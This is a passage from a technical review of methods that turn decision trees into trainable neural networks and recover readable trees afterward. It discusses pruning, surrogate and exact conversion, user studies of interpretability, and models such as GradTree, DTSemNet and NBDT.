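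Refitting is harder in reinforcement learning because the data do not contain a correct action for each situation. One substitute would be to give each leaf the action the soft tree chooses most often for the inputs that reach it.

### From 1,023 splits to one

Moayyedi and Yang combined annealing, a penalty and pruning to produce a maintenance rule for steel bridges. Inspectors record the share of a bridge's girders in each of four conditions, from best to worst. Each year, the rule picks one of five actions: doing nothing, maintenance, repair, rehabilitation or replacement. A simulation adds up the cost of the actions and the risk of failure over 200 years, discounting later costs by 3% a year.

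They started with a soft tree of 1,023 oblique splits and random weights, not with a reference tree. During training, they raised the slope from 1 to 100 and penalised the absolute feature weights. They then hardened the tree and simplified it in three steps:

1. Remove splits whose feature weights are all close to zero. The bias alone decides these, so every input takes the same branch.
2. Remove branches that no input can reach. If one split requires x₁ + x₂ > 5, a later split on that path can't send anything to a branch that requires x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0. A linear program, a standard method for problems with linear constraints, checks whether any input satisfies all the conditions on a path.
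3. Merge two leaves under the same split if they have the same label.

The second and third steps leave every prediction unchanged, and both are just as useful for a tree read from the weights of a converted network. For axis-aligned splits, comparing the thresholds on each path is enough to find the unreachable branches.

Only one split remained. The rule is to repair if 5.72s₁ − 0.663s₂ − 3.88 ≤ 0 and to do maintenance otherwise, where s₁ is the share of girders in the best condition and s₂ is the share in the second best.

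The average cost was 1,541 for an ordinary network, 1,577 for the soft tree and 1,594 for the single split. Costs varied so much between the 1,000 simulated runs that each average is uncertain by more than 20, so hardening and pruning had no clear effect. Making the penalty ten times stronger had a larger effect, raising the soft tree's cost to 3,754, while making it ten times weaker made almost no difference.

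The single split also cost less than two conventional methods in a new set of runs (1,591, against 2,133 and 1,759). Moayyedi and Yang lowered the cost to 1,561 by adding a rule to rehabilitate whenever more than 10% of girders were in the worst condition. A person can easily add such a rule to a tree. All of these costs depend on assumed prices and repair effects, which Moayyedi and Yang say bridge owners would need to check.

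Even one oblique split is easy to misread. Moayyedi and Yang summarise theirs by saying that maintenance may be enough if more girders are in the best condition than in the second best. But with 60% in the best condition and 30% in the second best, the formula gives −0.65, which means repair. Since the shares can't add up to more than 1, the cut-off for s₁, the share in the best condition, always lies between 0.68 and 0.71. The split is therefore nearly axis-aligned, and a plainer version would be to do maintenance if more than about 70% of the girders are in the best condition, and otherwise to repair.

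### Surrogate trees

If training has changed the path connections, one option is to ignore the weights and fit a new tree to the network's predictions. Craven and Shavlik's TREPAN does this by labeling the training examples with the network's predictions instead of the true outcomes, then growing a tree on them.

TREPAN adds generated inputs, labelled the same way, so that it chooses even its lowest splits using at least 1,000 examples. A split can also require a minimum number of conditions from a list, such as any two of three. Such splits are harder to read than a single threshold, but one can replace several ordinary splits.

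| Dataset | Network's accuracy | C4.5 tree | TREPAN tree | TREPAN's agreement with the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein coding | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

The extracted trees were more accurate than trees fitted directly to the data, although the difference on DNA promoters was not statistically significant. They averaged 9 to 12 splits, while C4.5 used 155 for protein coding. Craven and Shavlik limited the extracted trees to 15 splits, and they warn that a tree may have to be very large to agree closely with some networks.

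A surrogate tree can perform much worse than the network on harder tasks. Marton's imitation trees came close to the network on three of the five control tasks but failed on LunarLander and Pendulum, despite averaging 292 nodes. They still did better than the hardened soft trees on all five, so a surrogate is worth trying even when hardening is possible.

### Exact conversion and the size of the result

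A tree can reproduce the trained network exactly if every unit in the network switches between a limited number of simple behaviours. The three-layer network with hard units is an easy case, because its output depends only on whether each split unit gives +1 or −1. Listing the output for every combination of these values gives an exact tree.

In the earlier example where training changed leaf C's connections, two leaves fired together and the network returned 60. Running the network on all four combinations of split outcomes gives 10, 10, 60 and 20, so it still matches a tree with three leaves, but leaf B now predicts 60 instead of 40. A reader can't detect this change from leaf B's own weights alone. With 31 splits there are about two billion combinations, although many are impossible.

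*Neural Networks are Decision Trees* (Aytekin, 2022) describes the general method. Once we know which ReLU units are on, meaning their totals are positive, the network is a linear formula in the input features. The tree tests the units one after another, and each leaf stores the formula for its combination of on and off units.

Take the network f(x) = ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(2 − x). The first unit is on if x > 1, and the second if x < 2. If only the second is on, the output is 2 − x. If both are on, it is 1, and if only the first is on, it is x − 1. The units can't both be off, so the tree that exactly matches the network has three leaves instead of four.

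Each additional unit can double the number of leaves. Aytekin notes that a first layer of 64 units already gives up to 2⁶⁴ branches, or about 18 billion billion. Removing branches that no input can reach helps in small cases. Aytekin trained a network with four hidden units to compute x², and this pruning reduced its tree from 16 leaves to five. The tree's regions were different for positive and negative x, which showed that the network had not learned the curve's symmetry.

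No finite tree can exactly reproduce a network with smooth activation functions, because the slope of those functions changes continuously. This affects most tree-initialised networks, which use sigmoids or tanh. Converting one to a tree requires first replacing its activation functions with hard units or approximations made of straight segments, and either replacement can change the network's predictions.

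In *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025) keep the tree smaller by building only the branches that their data reach. In their tests, memory use grew slightly more slowly than the square of the number of hidden units. They estimate that a network with 10,000 hidden units would need between 31 and 630 gigabytes of memory.

Their tree matches the network exactly on the data used to build it, but a new input may need a branch that the tree doesn't have. Only the original network can supply that branch, so it has to stay available. Removing only the branches that no input can reach would avoid this problem, but it would take much more memory and time.

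The result is exact but not readable. Every split can involve all the features, every leaf holds a formula instead of one prediction, and there may be thousands of leaves. In Monke and colleagues' experiments on explanations, most of the networks had only 12 hidden units, but even that allows 4,096 on-off combinations. They call the trees too complex to understand and use them to calculate how much each feature contributed to a prediction. Their conclusion that the conversion avoids the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is therefore too strong. An exact tree is usually too large to read, so a readable tree usually has to be a small surrogate that sometimes misrepresents the network.

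### Checks on the recovered tree

The recovered tree needs its own test on data not used for training, pruning or refitting. The test must measure the tree's accuracy and its agreement with both the network and the reference tree. For a control task, reward over complete runs replaces accuracy.

Suppose the bank's reference tree classifies 84% of test cases correctly, the trained network 89% and the recovered tree 85%. The recovered tree agrees with the reference tree on 98% of cases and with the network on 92%. Hardening has then lost four of the five percentage points that training gained. If the recovered tree had also scored 89%, the bank could replace the network with it.

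Repeating the measurements after each step shows which step causes a loss. If accuracy drops when the splits become hard, steeper slopes or refitted leaves may help. If it drops when each split is reduced to one feature, the data may require oblique splits.

It is also useful to compare the hardened tree with a tree of the same size fitted directly to the data. On Moayyedi and Yang's artificial classification task, the hardened tree reached 91.8% and an ordinary tree 57.1%, but the hardened tree had 63 splits and the ordinary one at most 15. Their comparison therefore can't separate the benefit of the training method from that of a larger tree with oblique splits.

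If the recovered tree replaces the network, disagreement between the two matters only if it affects accuracy, because the tree's rules explain its own predictions. If the bank keeps the network and uses the tree to explain its decisions, 92% agreement means that the tree reaches a different decision for 8% of applicants, so its rules don't explain the network's decisions in those cases.

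## Starting from rules written by people, and testing whether people understand the result

Some reference trees are written by people instead of fitted to data. A loan officer might write the bank's policy as three questions, and a doctor might do the same for ordering a test. Conversion and training work as before, but training can now overrule a person's judgment. Moving a fitted threshold from 10,354.5 to 9,800 replaces one estimate with another, whereas a loan officer who chose 10,000 may have had a reason that the training data don't contain.

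The baseline of refitted trees is also unavailable here, because no algorithm produced the tree. Only its author can judge which changes are acceptable.

People do seem to care which rules a model uses. *Editable XAI* describes a study, run before its system was built, in which 14 students wrote decision trees for predicting income, house prices and heart disease. Each student could copy from a more accurate guideline tree, but most preferred rules that followed their own logic. One said that "the more I focused on accuracy, like, the less I used logic". They were much less attached to their thresholds, and often asked for help with them. This suggests that a tree's author would rarely object to training that changes only the thresholds, but might object to training that replaces features.

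### Human rules as a start for reinforcement learning

Silva and Gombolay (2019), in *Encoding Human Domain Knowledge to Warm Start Reinforcement Learning*, used rules written by people to let a learning system skip its initial phase of random actions. In a complicated game, random actions may never produce a reward for the system to learn from.

Silva and Gombolay's networks, ProLoNets, have one soft split per rule and multiply the probabilities along each path. For balancing a pole on a cart, a person might give the rule "if the cart is right of centre, move left; otherwise, move right." This becomes a split on the cart's position at 0. The slope starts at 1, so a cart 2 units to the right moves left with a probability of 0.88. At 0.1 units, the probability is only 0.52. Silva and Gombolay see some softness as useful because it makes the system try other actions.

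Training can also add splits to a ProLoNet that the original tree's author didn't write. A deeper copy of the network, with a random new split in place of each leaf, trains alongside the original. If a leaf gives similar weight to several actions, and the two leaves that replace it in the copy favor particular actions much more strongly, the algorithm adds the new split to the original network.

The clearest results come from full games of StarCraft II against the game's built-in opponents, with starting rules written by one of the researchers.

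| Opponent | Wins before training | Wins after training | Wins by all other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very easy | 14.1% | 100% | 0% |
| Easy | 10.9% | 100% | 0% |
| Medium | 11.3% | 82.2% | 0% |
| Hard | 10.7% | 26% | 0% |

The other methods included DJINN and an imitation method, which both had access to the same human rules. In a smaller StarCraft task, a ProLoNet with random starting weights scored −1.3, while one with the same layout and weights taken from the human rules scored 8.9. Reversing the signs of about 5% of those starting values cut the score to 5.1. The values copied from the tree clearly mattered here, unlike in Yu and colleagues' largest dataset.

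Silva and Gombolay also asked 15 people, mostly computer science students, to write rules for two drones tracking wildfires. They built decision trees from ready-made checks, such as whether a fire was to the west. The reward was the negative distance to the fires, so values closer to zero are better. Training raised the median reward for the participants' rules from −23 to −7.9. Randomly initialised networks improved from −87 to −52, which was still worse than the participants' untrained rules.

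The study measured only reward. It doesn't report how far training moved the policies from the participants' rules, or whether the participants could still understand the trained policies.

### From a user's tree to a network and back

CoExplain, the system presented in *Editable XAI*, returns the result of training to the user as a tree. One round works as follows:

1. **Writing.** The user builds a tree from a list of features. In the study, trees had at most four levels and 16 leaves.
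2. **Parsing.** The system converts the tree into a network with rectified sums. For each class, an output unit adds up the activities of the paths that predict it and caps the total at 1.
3. **Adding spare units.** The system adds units with zero weights, and layers that pass values on unchanged, so that training can extend the tree.
4. **Training.** The user chooses between training only the thresholds and training everything, and sets the penalties for departing from the old tree.
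5. **Recovering a tree.** CART fits a surrogate tree to the network's predictions.
6. **Reviewing.** The user sees both trees side by side with a list of the changes, accepts all or some of them, edits further, and can start another round.

The parsing is exact only with hard splits, though the researchers describe it as exact and use sigmoids with a slope of 1 in their formulas. For example, a user's tree might predict a high income only for married people with an education level above 13, where marriage is coded as 1 and split at 0.5. A married person at level 14 gets shares of 0.62 and 0.73, so the path to "high" has an activity of 0.62 + 0.73 − 1 = 0.35. The path for unmarried people leads to "low" and has an activity of 0.38. Even before training, the network therefore predicts a low income for this person, while the user's tree predicts a high one. Steeper slopes would prevent this.

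Spare units in the layer of rectified sums can never start learning, because their incoming and outgoing weights are all zero, so they output 0 and receive no gradient. Spare split units output 0.5 and can learn, but they all receive the same gradient and remain copies of one another. Giving the spare units random incoming weights would solve both problems, and starting their outgoing weights at zero would keep the network's initial predictions unchanged.

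Another difference is that in step 5 the user edits a surrogate tree rather than the network itself. In the main study, the surrogates matched their networks on about 97% of cases. But a newly fitted tree may arrange the splits differently, and one participant was confused when the system proposed swapping age and cholesterol.

Participants accepted about 90% of the proposed edits. They may have agreed with the edits, or they may have deferred to the system. One participant said of a feature that the system kept removing, "maybe I should just follow the AI and see". Another objected that the system had dropped bathrooms and bedrooms from a tree that predicted house prices. A high acceptance rate doesn't show that the trained tree still expresses what its author meant.

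### Measured and felt understanding

*Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, distinguishes between objective understanding of a model, which researchers test with a task, and subjective understanding, which they usually record with a questionnaire. A common task is forward simulation, in which participants predict the model's output for new inputs. *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (2023) argues that we should expect objective and subjective understanding to differ, since people have misconceptions and don't know what they have missed.

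*Specifying and Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Policies through Simulatable Machine Learning* (Tambwekar, Silva and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which 231 participants watched short videos of a simulated car on a highway and predicted its next actions, first without an explanation and then with one. Those given a decision tree got over one more answer right out of four than those given a written description. Yet participants rated a simplified text as more useful than the tree. Those with little computing experience also predicted better with the simplified text.

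Model size may affect measured and felt understanding in opposite ways. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019) tested people on trees, logistic regression and neural networks, and found that they became slower and less accurate as the number of operations grew. But *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) describes a study of 100 students in which larger models did not reduce felt understanding and may have increased it. It also cites medical experts who rejected a tree's rules for being too short. Pruning a trained tree could therefore make it easier to use but less convincing.

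Ratings may be least reliable when an explanation is partly wrong, as a surrogate tree usually is. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed 200 people line charts with highlighted regions that supposedly drove a simulated classifier. The highlights overlapped the true region by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. Participants predicted the classifier's output less accurately at 70% and 55% than at 100%, and the result for 85% was inconclusive. Their ratings were related to how accurately they predicted only when the highlights were fully correct. Some participants predicted well but described the wrong pattern, so a good prediction score doesn't prove that someone knows what drives the classifier. These percentages can't serve as a minimum for agreement between a tree and a network, because they measure how much a highlight overlaps the true region.

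### Are trained trees easier to follow than networks?

Silva and colleagues gave 15 people three models for the pole-balancing task: a hardened tree, a hardened rule list and a network. Participants worked out by hand what each model would do in five situations, then rated how interpretable and usable it was. They rated the tree and the rule list significantly higher than the network and finished significantly faster with them.

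The network was simplified by removing its activation functions and reducing its weights to two values. Participants who later saw the full network said they would have given up on it, so the comparison probably understates the trees' advantage. The study shows that tracing a tree takes less work than doing a network's arithmetic, but it reports only ratings and times, not how many answers were right.

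Paleja, Silva and colleagues (2019) reported similar results in *Interpretable and Personalized Apprenticeship Scheduling*. They trained tree-shaped networks to imitate human schedulers, then hardened them into discrete decision trees. Participants found these trees more interpretable than ordinary networks, easier to simulate and quicker to validate.

Evidence that hard trees are easier to read than soft ones is weaker. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) calls hard, axis-aligned trees substantially more interpretable, based on its authors' own comparison of drawn trees. The conclusion is plausible, but the paper did not test it with users.

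### What the *Editable XAI* experiment measured

The main study in *Editable XAI* had 43 participants, all aged 19 to 30 and recruited through a university. Fifteen could only read the model's tree, 14 could edit it by hand, and 14 could edit it with CoExplain's help. Everyone worked on the same three topics as in the earlier study, with 20 cases each.

To create a conflict between the participants and the model, the researchers divided each dataset by gender or by the age of the house, trained the model on one part, and gave participants a guideline tree based on the other. For each case, participants predicted the model's answer twice, first without seeing the model's tree and then with the tree in view. The table gives the share of correct predictions, followed by average ratings on a scale from −3 to 3.

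| | Read only | Edit by hand | Edit with CoExplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, tree hidden / in view | 66.6% / 77.1% | 80.6% / 87.5% | 81.4% / 91.9% |
| House prices, tree hidden / in view | 61.6% / 61.9% | 82.5% / 89.6% | 80.6% / 87.6% |
| Heart disease, tree hidden / in view | 60.5% / 74.4% | 89.2% / 92.8% | 84.4% / 93.9% |
| "I understand the decisions" | 0.31 | 1.69 | 1.36 |
| "I understand the rules" | 0.64 | 1.86 | 1.77 |

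Both editing groups did significantly better than the read-only group on predictions and ratings. The researchers attribute this to the editing itself, because people remember what they produce better than what they only read. But the groups were predicting different models: those who edited by hand were predicting rules they had written, while the read-only group had unfamiliar rules that conflicted with their guidelines. Giving each edited tree to a second person, who could only read it, would separate the effect of editing from that of having an easier or more agreeable tree.

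The read-only scores are surprisingly low, which suggests that people won't necessarily use a tree even if it is small and accurate. If those trees matched the model about as well as the study's average of 97%, anyone who traced them correctly would have scored close to 97%. On house prices, having the tree in view raised the score by only 0.3 points. One participant complained that more bedrooms led to a low price "when logically it should be high". Some people may have misread the tree, and others may have answered with what seemed sensible to them.

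The models also differed in accuracy and in how closely they followed the guidelines.

| | Read only | Edit by hand | Edit with CoExplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the model's original kind of data | 78.9% | 59.8% | 69.9% |
| Accuracy on the guidelines' kind of data | 49.5% | 71.4% | 75.7% |
| Edits separating the tree from the guideline tree | 13.7 | 3.1 | 6.6 |
| Editing time in minutes | – | 7.2 | 3.4 |

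Compared with editing by hand, CoExplain gained 10 points on the original kind of data and halved the editing time, but the trees ended up about twice as far from the guidelines. People in the two groups predicted their models' outputs about equally well, with no significant difference. This suggests that training under the user's control need not make a tree harder to predict, but with 14 people per group, the study could easily have missed a moderate loss of predictability.

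### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have compared how well people understand the same tree before and after neural training. Tambwekar and colleagues come close with a method that turns written instructions into a tree, trains it, and then converts it back into a discrete tree. They print one original tree next to its trained version, but the trees in their experiment came straight from human-written rules, without neural training.

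The closest experiment is in *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems* (Paleja, Chang and colleagues, 2024). Fifty people played a cooking game with a computer teammate, ten in each of five conditions. In one condition, the teammate's tree trained for five minutes between rounds, and the player then saw the updated version. Scores in this condition improved over the rounds in one of the two kitchens, as they did for players who edited the tree themselves. Players who saw an unchanging tree did no better than those who had the same teammate but never saw its tree. The researchers measured scores, workload and opinions, but did not ask players to predict the teammate's actions. The starting trees had only two or three leaves.

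A direct test could randomly assign participants to three groups. One group would study the reference tree and predict its answers, and another would do the same with the tree recovered after training. The third would study the reference tree but predict the trained network's answers, like bank staff who explain a new model with the old rules. All three groups would judge the same cases, name the deciding condition, and rate how well they understood the model.

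If the trained network agrees with the reference tree on 90% of inputs, someone who follows the old rules perfectly will predict the network's output correctly 90% of the time. Only about two of 20 random cases would reveal the difference, so the test should include many more cases where the network and tree disagree, and report the results on those cases separately. It should also include cases where both give the same answer for different reasons. In those cases, only the question about the deciding condition can reveal that someone is still following the old rules.

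## Other models that combine trees and networks

Conversion starts with a finished tree, but other models combine trees and networks without one. Some learn a tree by gradient descent from random weights, and others attach a tree to a network that first turns the raw input into features. Rodríguez-Salas similarly distinguishes differentiable trees from methods that map fitted trees to networks, such as Symbolic Branch Networks. The four properties of a readable tree are a useful test for all of these models.

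### Soft trees learned from random weights

In *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, Frosst and Hinton (2017) chose the tree's depth in advance and learned everything else by gradient descent. Every split is soft and oblique, and sends a share σ(β(w·x + b)) of the input to the right, where β is the slope. Every leaf holds learned class probabilities. The loss measures each leaf's error separately and weights it by the share of the input that reaches that leaf. The printed formula for the loss takes the logarithm of a negative number, which is presumably a misprint.

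When a tree is trained from random starting weights, a split can get stuck sending almost every input to the same side, because its gradient there is close to zero. A converted tree doesn't have this problem. Frosst and Hinton added a penalty for splits that use their two branches unequally, and halved its strength at each level down the tree because uneven splits may be appropriate lower down.

They also trained trees on a mixture of the true labels and a more accurate network's predictions, which is called distillation. The table shows test accuracy on images of handwritten digits (MNIST), Connect Four positions, and measurements of printed letters.

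| Task | Depth | Tree trained on labels | Tree taught by a network | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 8 | 94.45% | 96.76% | 99.21% |
| Connect Four | 8 | 78.63% | 80.60% | – |
| Letters | 9 | 78.0% | 81.0% | 95.9% |

The teacher closed about half of the gap on MNIST but only a sixth on letters, where the teacher was a group of networks.

Averaging all the leaves was slightly more accurate, but an explanation would then involve all 255 splits of a depth-8 tree. Frosst and Hinton therefore used only the leaf with the largest share, which reduces the explanation to eight splits. Each split still weighs all 784 pixels of an MNIST image. A reader can view these weights as a picture, which makes sense for some splits. For example, one split in a smaller tree separates 3s from 8s by checking the two places where extra ink would close the loops of a 3. On tabular data, the reader has only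 a list of weights. Of the four properties, only the fixed prediction in each leaf clearly holds.

*Deep Neural Decision Trees* keeps single-feature splits by dividing each feature's range into bins. With n cut points β₁ to βₙ in increasing order, a feature x gets n + 1 scores, one per bin. The first is x, the second is 2x − β₁, the third is 3x − β₁ − β₂, and so on. Each score exceeds the one before it exactly when x is above the corresponding cut point, so the highest score belongs to the bin that contains x. Dividing the scores by a temperature and applying a softmax turns them into shares for the bins.

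The paper's example has cut points at 0.33 and 0.66. For x = 0.5, the scores are 0.5, 0.67 and 0.51, and the shares depend on the temperature as follows.

| Temperature | Lower bin | Middle bin | Upper bin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| 0.1 | 0.13 | 0.72 | 0.15 |
| 0.01 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

With a single cut point, the two scores differ by x − β₁, so the upper bin's share is a sigmoid with a slope of 1 divided by the temperature.

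The model then creates a leaf for every combination of bins across all features, and multiplies the shares to get each leaf's weight. The number of leaves grows exponentially with the number of features. With one cut point per feature, 12 features give 4,096 leaves and 30 give more than a billion. The bank credit tree would need eight leaves instead of four. Seven would result in a refusal, and four of those would differ only in balance and age, which don't matter for someone who already has a loan.

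For datasets with more than 12 features, the researchers took a majority vote of ten trees, each using ten randomly chosen features, which they acknowledge sacrifices interpretability. This method did badly on some of these datasets. On the forest cover dataset, it classified 49.0% of examples correctly, compared with 93.9% for an ordinary decision tree. Counting ties, the ordinary tree had the highest accuracy on seven of the 14 datasets overall, and the new model and an ordinary neural network on five each.

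At a low temperature, the model has every readability property except small size. In Marton's experiments on two-class tasks, the model's trees averaged 887 nodes, counting splits and leaves, even though the model was limited to datasets with at most 12 features. CART's trees averaged 67 nodes.

### Hard splits on a single feature

Later models keep their splits hard throughout training, which avoids the losses that hardening can cause. Marton's GradTree does this with the straight-through estimator.

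GradTree starts with a full tree of a chosen depth. Each split stores a score and a threshold for every feature. Marton gives each feature its own threshold because a good threshold for one feature is usually meaningless for another. For example, 26.5 might suit age but not account balance. A prediction then works as follows:

1. A function called entmax turns a split's feature scores into shares that add up to 1. It resembles softmax, but can set some shares to exactly 0.
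2. The feature with the largest share gets a 1 and every other feature gets a 0, so the split tests only one feature.
3. A sigmoid of the feature's value minus its threshold gives a soft share, which the model rounds to 0 or 1.

When computing gradients, GradTree skips the rounding in steps 2 and 3 and uses the chosen feature's entmax share and the branch's soft share.

In the credit tree, an applicant with no loan and a balance of 10,000 has a soft share of 0.41 in the upper branch of the balance test, with the balance measured in thousands. The share rounds to 0, so the tree refuses the applicant. The gradient for the threshold depends on the steepness of the sigmoid at that point, 0.24, and on the difference between the tree's predictions for the two branches. If the applicant is 40, the upper branch leads to approval, and the gradient lowers the threshold if approval is the correct answer.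 If the applicant is 24, both branches lead to refusal, so the difference is zero and the applicant has no influence on the balance threshold.

Splits off the applicant's path get no gradient either, whereas a soft tree adjusts every split a little for every input.

After training, each split keeps only its chosen feature and threshold, and Marton removes every branch that no training example reaches. The final trees have three of the four properties by construction. Their size depends on the task. They averaged 54 nodes on two-class tasks, compared with 67 for CART, and 86 on tasks with more classes, compared with 76 for CART.

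GradTree beat CART on most of Marton's small two-class datasets, but CART did better on those with more than two classes. GradTree also overfitted less. Its macro-F1 score on two-class tasks was 0.051 lower on test data than on training data, while CART's was 0.183 lower. GradTree took 35 seconds to train on average, while CART took less than a second.

Marton also replaced the straight-through estimator with two alternatives. The average macro-F1 scores were:

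| Method | Two classes | More classes |
|---|---|---|
| Straight-through | 0.771 | 0.699 |
| Gradual hardening of the feature choice | 0.759 | 0.601 |
| Random sampling of the feature choice (Gumbel-Softmax) | 0.569 | 0.297 |

Gradual hardening came close on two-class tasks. Random sampling did much worse. Marton attributes this to random changes near the top of the tree, which disrupt everything below them.

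GradTree has more trouble with complicated data. On 19 larger or harder two-class datasets, it averaged 0.725, while CART averaged 0.749. Marton says one likely reason is that the gradient can show that a split's current feature is a poor choice, but not which feature would be better. Finding a good one therefore often takes trial and error, which gets harder as the number of features grows. Trees deeper than about ten levels are also difficult, because the full tree doubles in size with each level.

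In reinforcement learning, training a hard tree directly had a clearer advantage. On three of the five control tasks discussed earlier, Marton's trees did about as well as an ordinary network. On Pendulum, they scored −323, far better than the hardened soft trees and the imitation trees. On LunarLander, they scored −57, better than both other kinds of tree but far below the network. Marton's trees averaged about 50 nodes, roughly a sixth as many as the imitation trees.

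In one of Marton's examples, a readable tree helped reveal a flaw in what an agent had learned. The agent consistently crossed a small grid world to reach a goal without stepping into lava, but its tree contained little more than rules for following the wall and avoiding lava. Marton suspected that the agent had learned one route instead of the task, and confirmed this by moving the goal and the lava, after which the agent got stuck. Agents controlled by networks had the same flaw, but nobody could have seen it in their weights. Training with random positions fixed the problem, and the new tree was still readable.

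GradTree could train an existing tree further, and it would keep single-feature splits and single paths without any freezing or masking. Marton names this as future work, for both fitted trees and expert rules, and *Deep Neural Decision Trees* made a similar suggestion in 2018. But a fitted tree doesn't supply all the numbers GradTree needs. A split on balance provides one threshold, but GradTree also needs thresholds for age and loan status, and someone has to choose how far the score for balance should exceed the others. Training may replace balance almost immediately if this margin is too small, or never if it is too large.

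### Hard splits on several features

Panda, Genest and colleagues (2024), in *Vanilla Gradient Descent for Oblique Decision Trees*, avoid the straight-through estimator for classification. Their network, DTSemNet, always predicts the same class as a hard oblique tree, yet ordinary gradient descent can train it. It works in three steps:

1. For each split, a unit computes the weighted sum z = w·x + b. A positive z means the input goes right, and a negative z means it goes left.
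2. Two further units compute ReLU(z) and ReLU(−z). One of them equals the size of z, and the other is 0.
3. Each leaf adds up all these values across the whole tree, but leaves out the value for the wrong answer at each split on its own path.

For the leaf that the input reaches, the omitted values are all zero, so it gets the highest possible score. Every other leaf has at least one violated condition on its path, and each violation lowers its score by the absolute value of z at that split.

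In the three-leaf example, the split totals are x₁ − 0.5 and x₂ − 0.3. The scores for two inputs are:

| Input | Split totals | Leaf A | Leaf B | Leaf C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.35) | 0.1 and 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| (0.6, 0.2) | 0.1 and −0.1 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The highest-scoring leaves are C and B, the same leaves that these inputs reach in the tree. Each class's score is the highest score among its leaves, so the network predicts the same class as the tree.

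Training can change only the weights and biases of the splits, so the paths stay intact. The tree's splits can be read directly from the network afterward, without hardening. But the leaf scores are not class probabilities, so only the predicted class matches the tree.

This design could also be useful for conversion. It can represent a fitted tree with single-feature splits exactly, using a weight of 1 on the tested feature and a bias of −t for each split. No slope needs to be chosen, because multiplying a split's total by any positive number leaves the predicted class unchanged. A ReLU's gradient also doesn't shrink with distance from the threshold, as a sigmoid's does. Training would make the splits oblique, as at level 3 of Yu and colleagues, unless a mask kept the other weights at zero. Panda and colleagues chose a height for each tree and learned the splits from data rather than converting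 a fitted tree, so it is unclear how well conversion would work.

They compared DTSemNet with CART, a straight-through method for oblique trees called DGT, and TAO, which improves a hard tree by refitting its nodes one level at a time. These are the accuracies on four of the larger datasets:

| Dataset | Height | DTSemNet | DGT | TAO | CART |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 8 | 96.2% | 94.0% | 95.1% | 85.6% |
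| Pen-written digits | 8 | 97.0% | 96.4% | 96.1% | 89.9% |
| Letters | 10 | 89.2% | 86.1% | 87.4% | 70.1% |
| Satellite images | 6 | 87.6% | 86.6% | 87.4% | 84.2% |

DTSemNet was best or tied for best on all 22 classification datasets in the two main comparisons. It led DGT by about one percentage point on average. It led TAO by about the same margin in the comparison that includes the four datasets above, but by an average of about six points in the other comparison, which limited trees to a height of 4.

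DTSemNet's hard trees also compare well with the soft trees Frosst and Hinton published in 2017. On MNIST, at the same depth, DTSemNet was 1.7 percentage points more accurate than their soft tree trained on labels, and nearly as accurate as the one trained on a neural network's predictions. On letter recognition, DTSemNet used one more level and was 8 points more accurate than the soft tree trained on a network's predictions.

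For regression, Panda and colleagues store a linear formula in each leaf, as model trees do, instead of a fixed prediction. They also need one straight-through step to select the leaf. *Approximation-Free Differentiable Oblique Decision Trees* argues that this step sends gradients through every leaf and so changes splits that were not close to affecting the prediction. This may help explain why the regression results were weaker. TAO had the lowest error on three of the five datasets where its results were available, and DTSemNet had the lowest on the other two.

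Oblique splits seem to matter for some control tasks. On LunarLander, DTSemNet scored 252.5 with a tree of height 5, slightly above a network's 245, while Marton's single-feature trees scored −57. The training methods differed, so this is only a rough comparison. But a tree of that height has up to 31 splits with eight weights each, which makes it harder to follow than the credit tree.

### Trees that use a network's features

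An axis-aligned split on one pixel gives very little information about an image. Li and colleagues describe a common compromise, in which a network turns the image into features and a tree then makes the decision from them.

*NBDT* (Wan, Dunlap and colleagues, 2020) replaces only the last layer of an image classifier with a decision tree. The original layer has one weight vector per class, and *NBDT* builds the tree by repeatedly pairing classes or groups of classes with similar weights. Each internal node gets the average of the weights of the classes below it. At each split, the model takes the dot product of the network's features with each branch's weights, and a softmax converts the two results into probabilities. This is a soft oblique split whose weights are the difference between the two branches' weights. The model multiplies the probabilities along each path and picks the class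 with the largest product.

Wan and colleagues then trained the network further with an extra loss term for the tree's predictions. The table gives accuracies for ResNet18 networks on three image datasets with 10, 100 and 200 classes.

| Dataset | Original network | Neural-backed tree | Ordinary tree on network features |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.97% | 94.82% | 93.97% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.92% | 77.09% | 64.45% |
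| TinyImageNet | 64.13% | 64.23% | 52.09% |

The tree matched or slightly beat the original network on the two harder datasets, but this was because of the extra training. When Wan and colleagues used the retrained network with its normal last layer, it scored 76.96% on CIFAR-100 and 66.55% on TinyImageNet. Replacing that layer with the tree lowered the TinyImageNet score by 2.3 points.

Each leaf stands for one class, so a tree for ten classes is small. But because the splits are soft, the model can predict a class even when the root gives the other branch a higher probability. Each split also depends on all of the network's features, and ResNet18 has 512 unnamed features.

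To make the splits readable, Wan and colleagues label each node with the closest shared category of its classes in WordNet, a dictionary that arranges nouns in a hierarchy. A node above "dog" and "cat" becomes "mammal". The label describes the classes below the node, not what the split measures. For example, the network may group birds with planes because both appear against the sky, but WordNet has no category for that. When Wan and colleagues tested the labels on classes absent from training, the split labelled "animal or vehicle" sent 75% of the images the right way, and "carnivore or ungulate" 68%. The labels are therefore informative, but often wrong for unfamiliar images.

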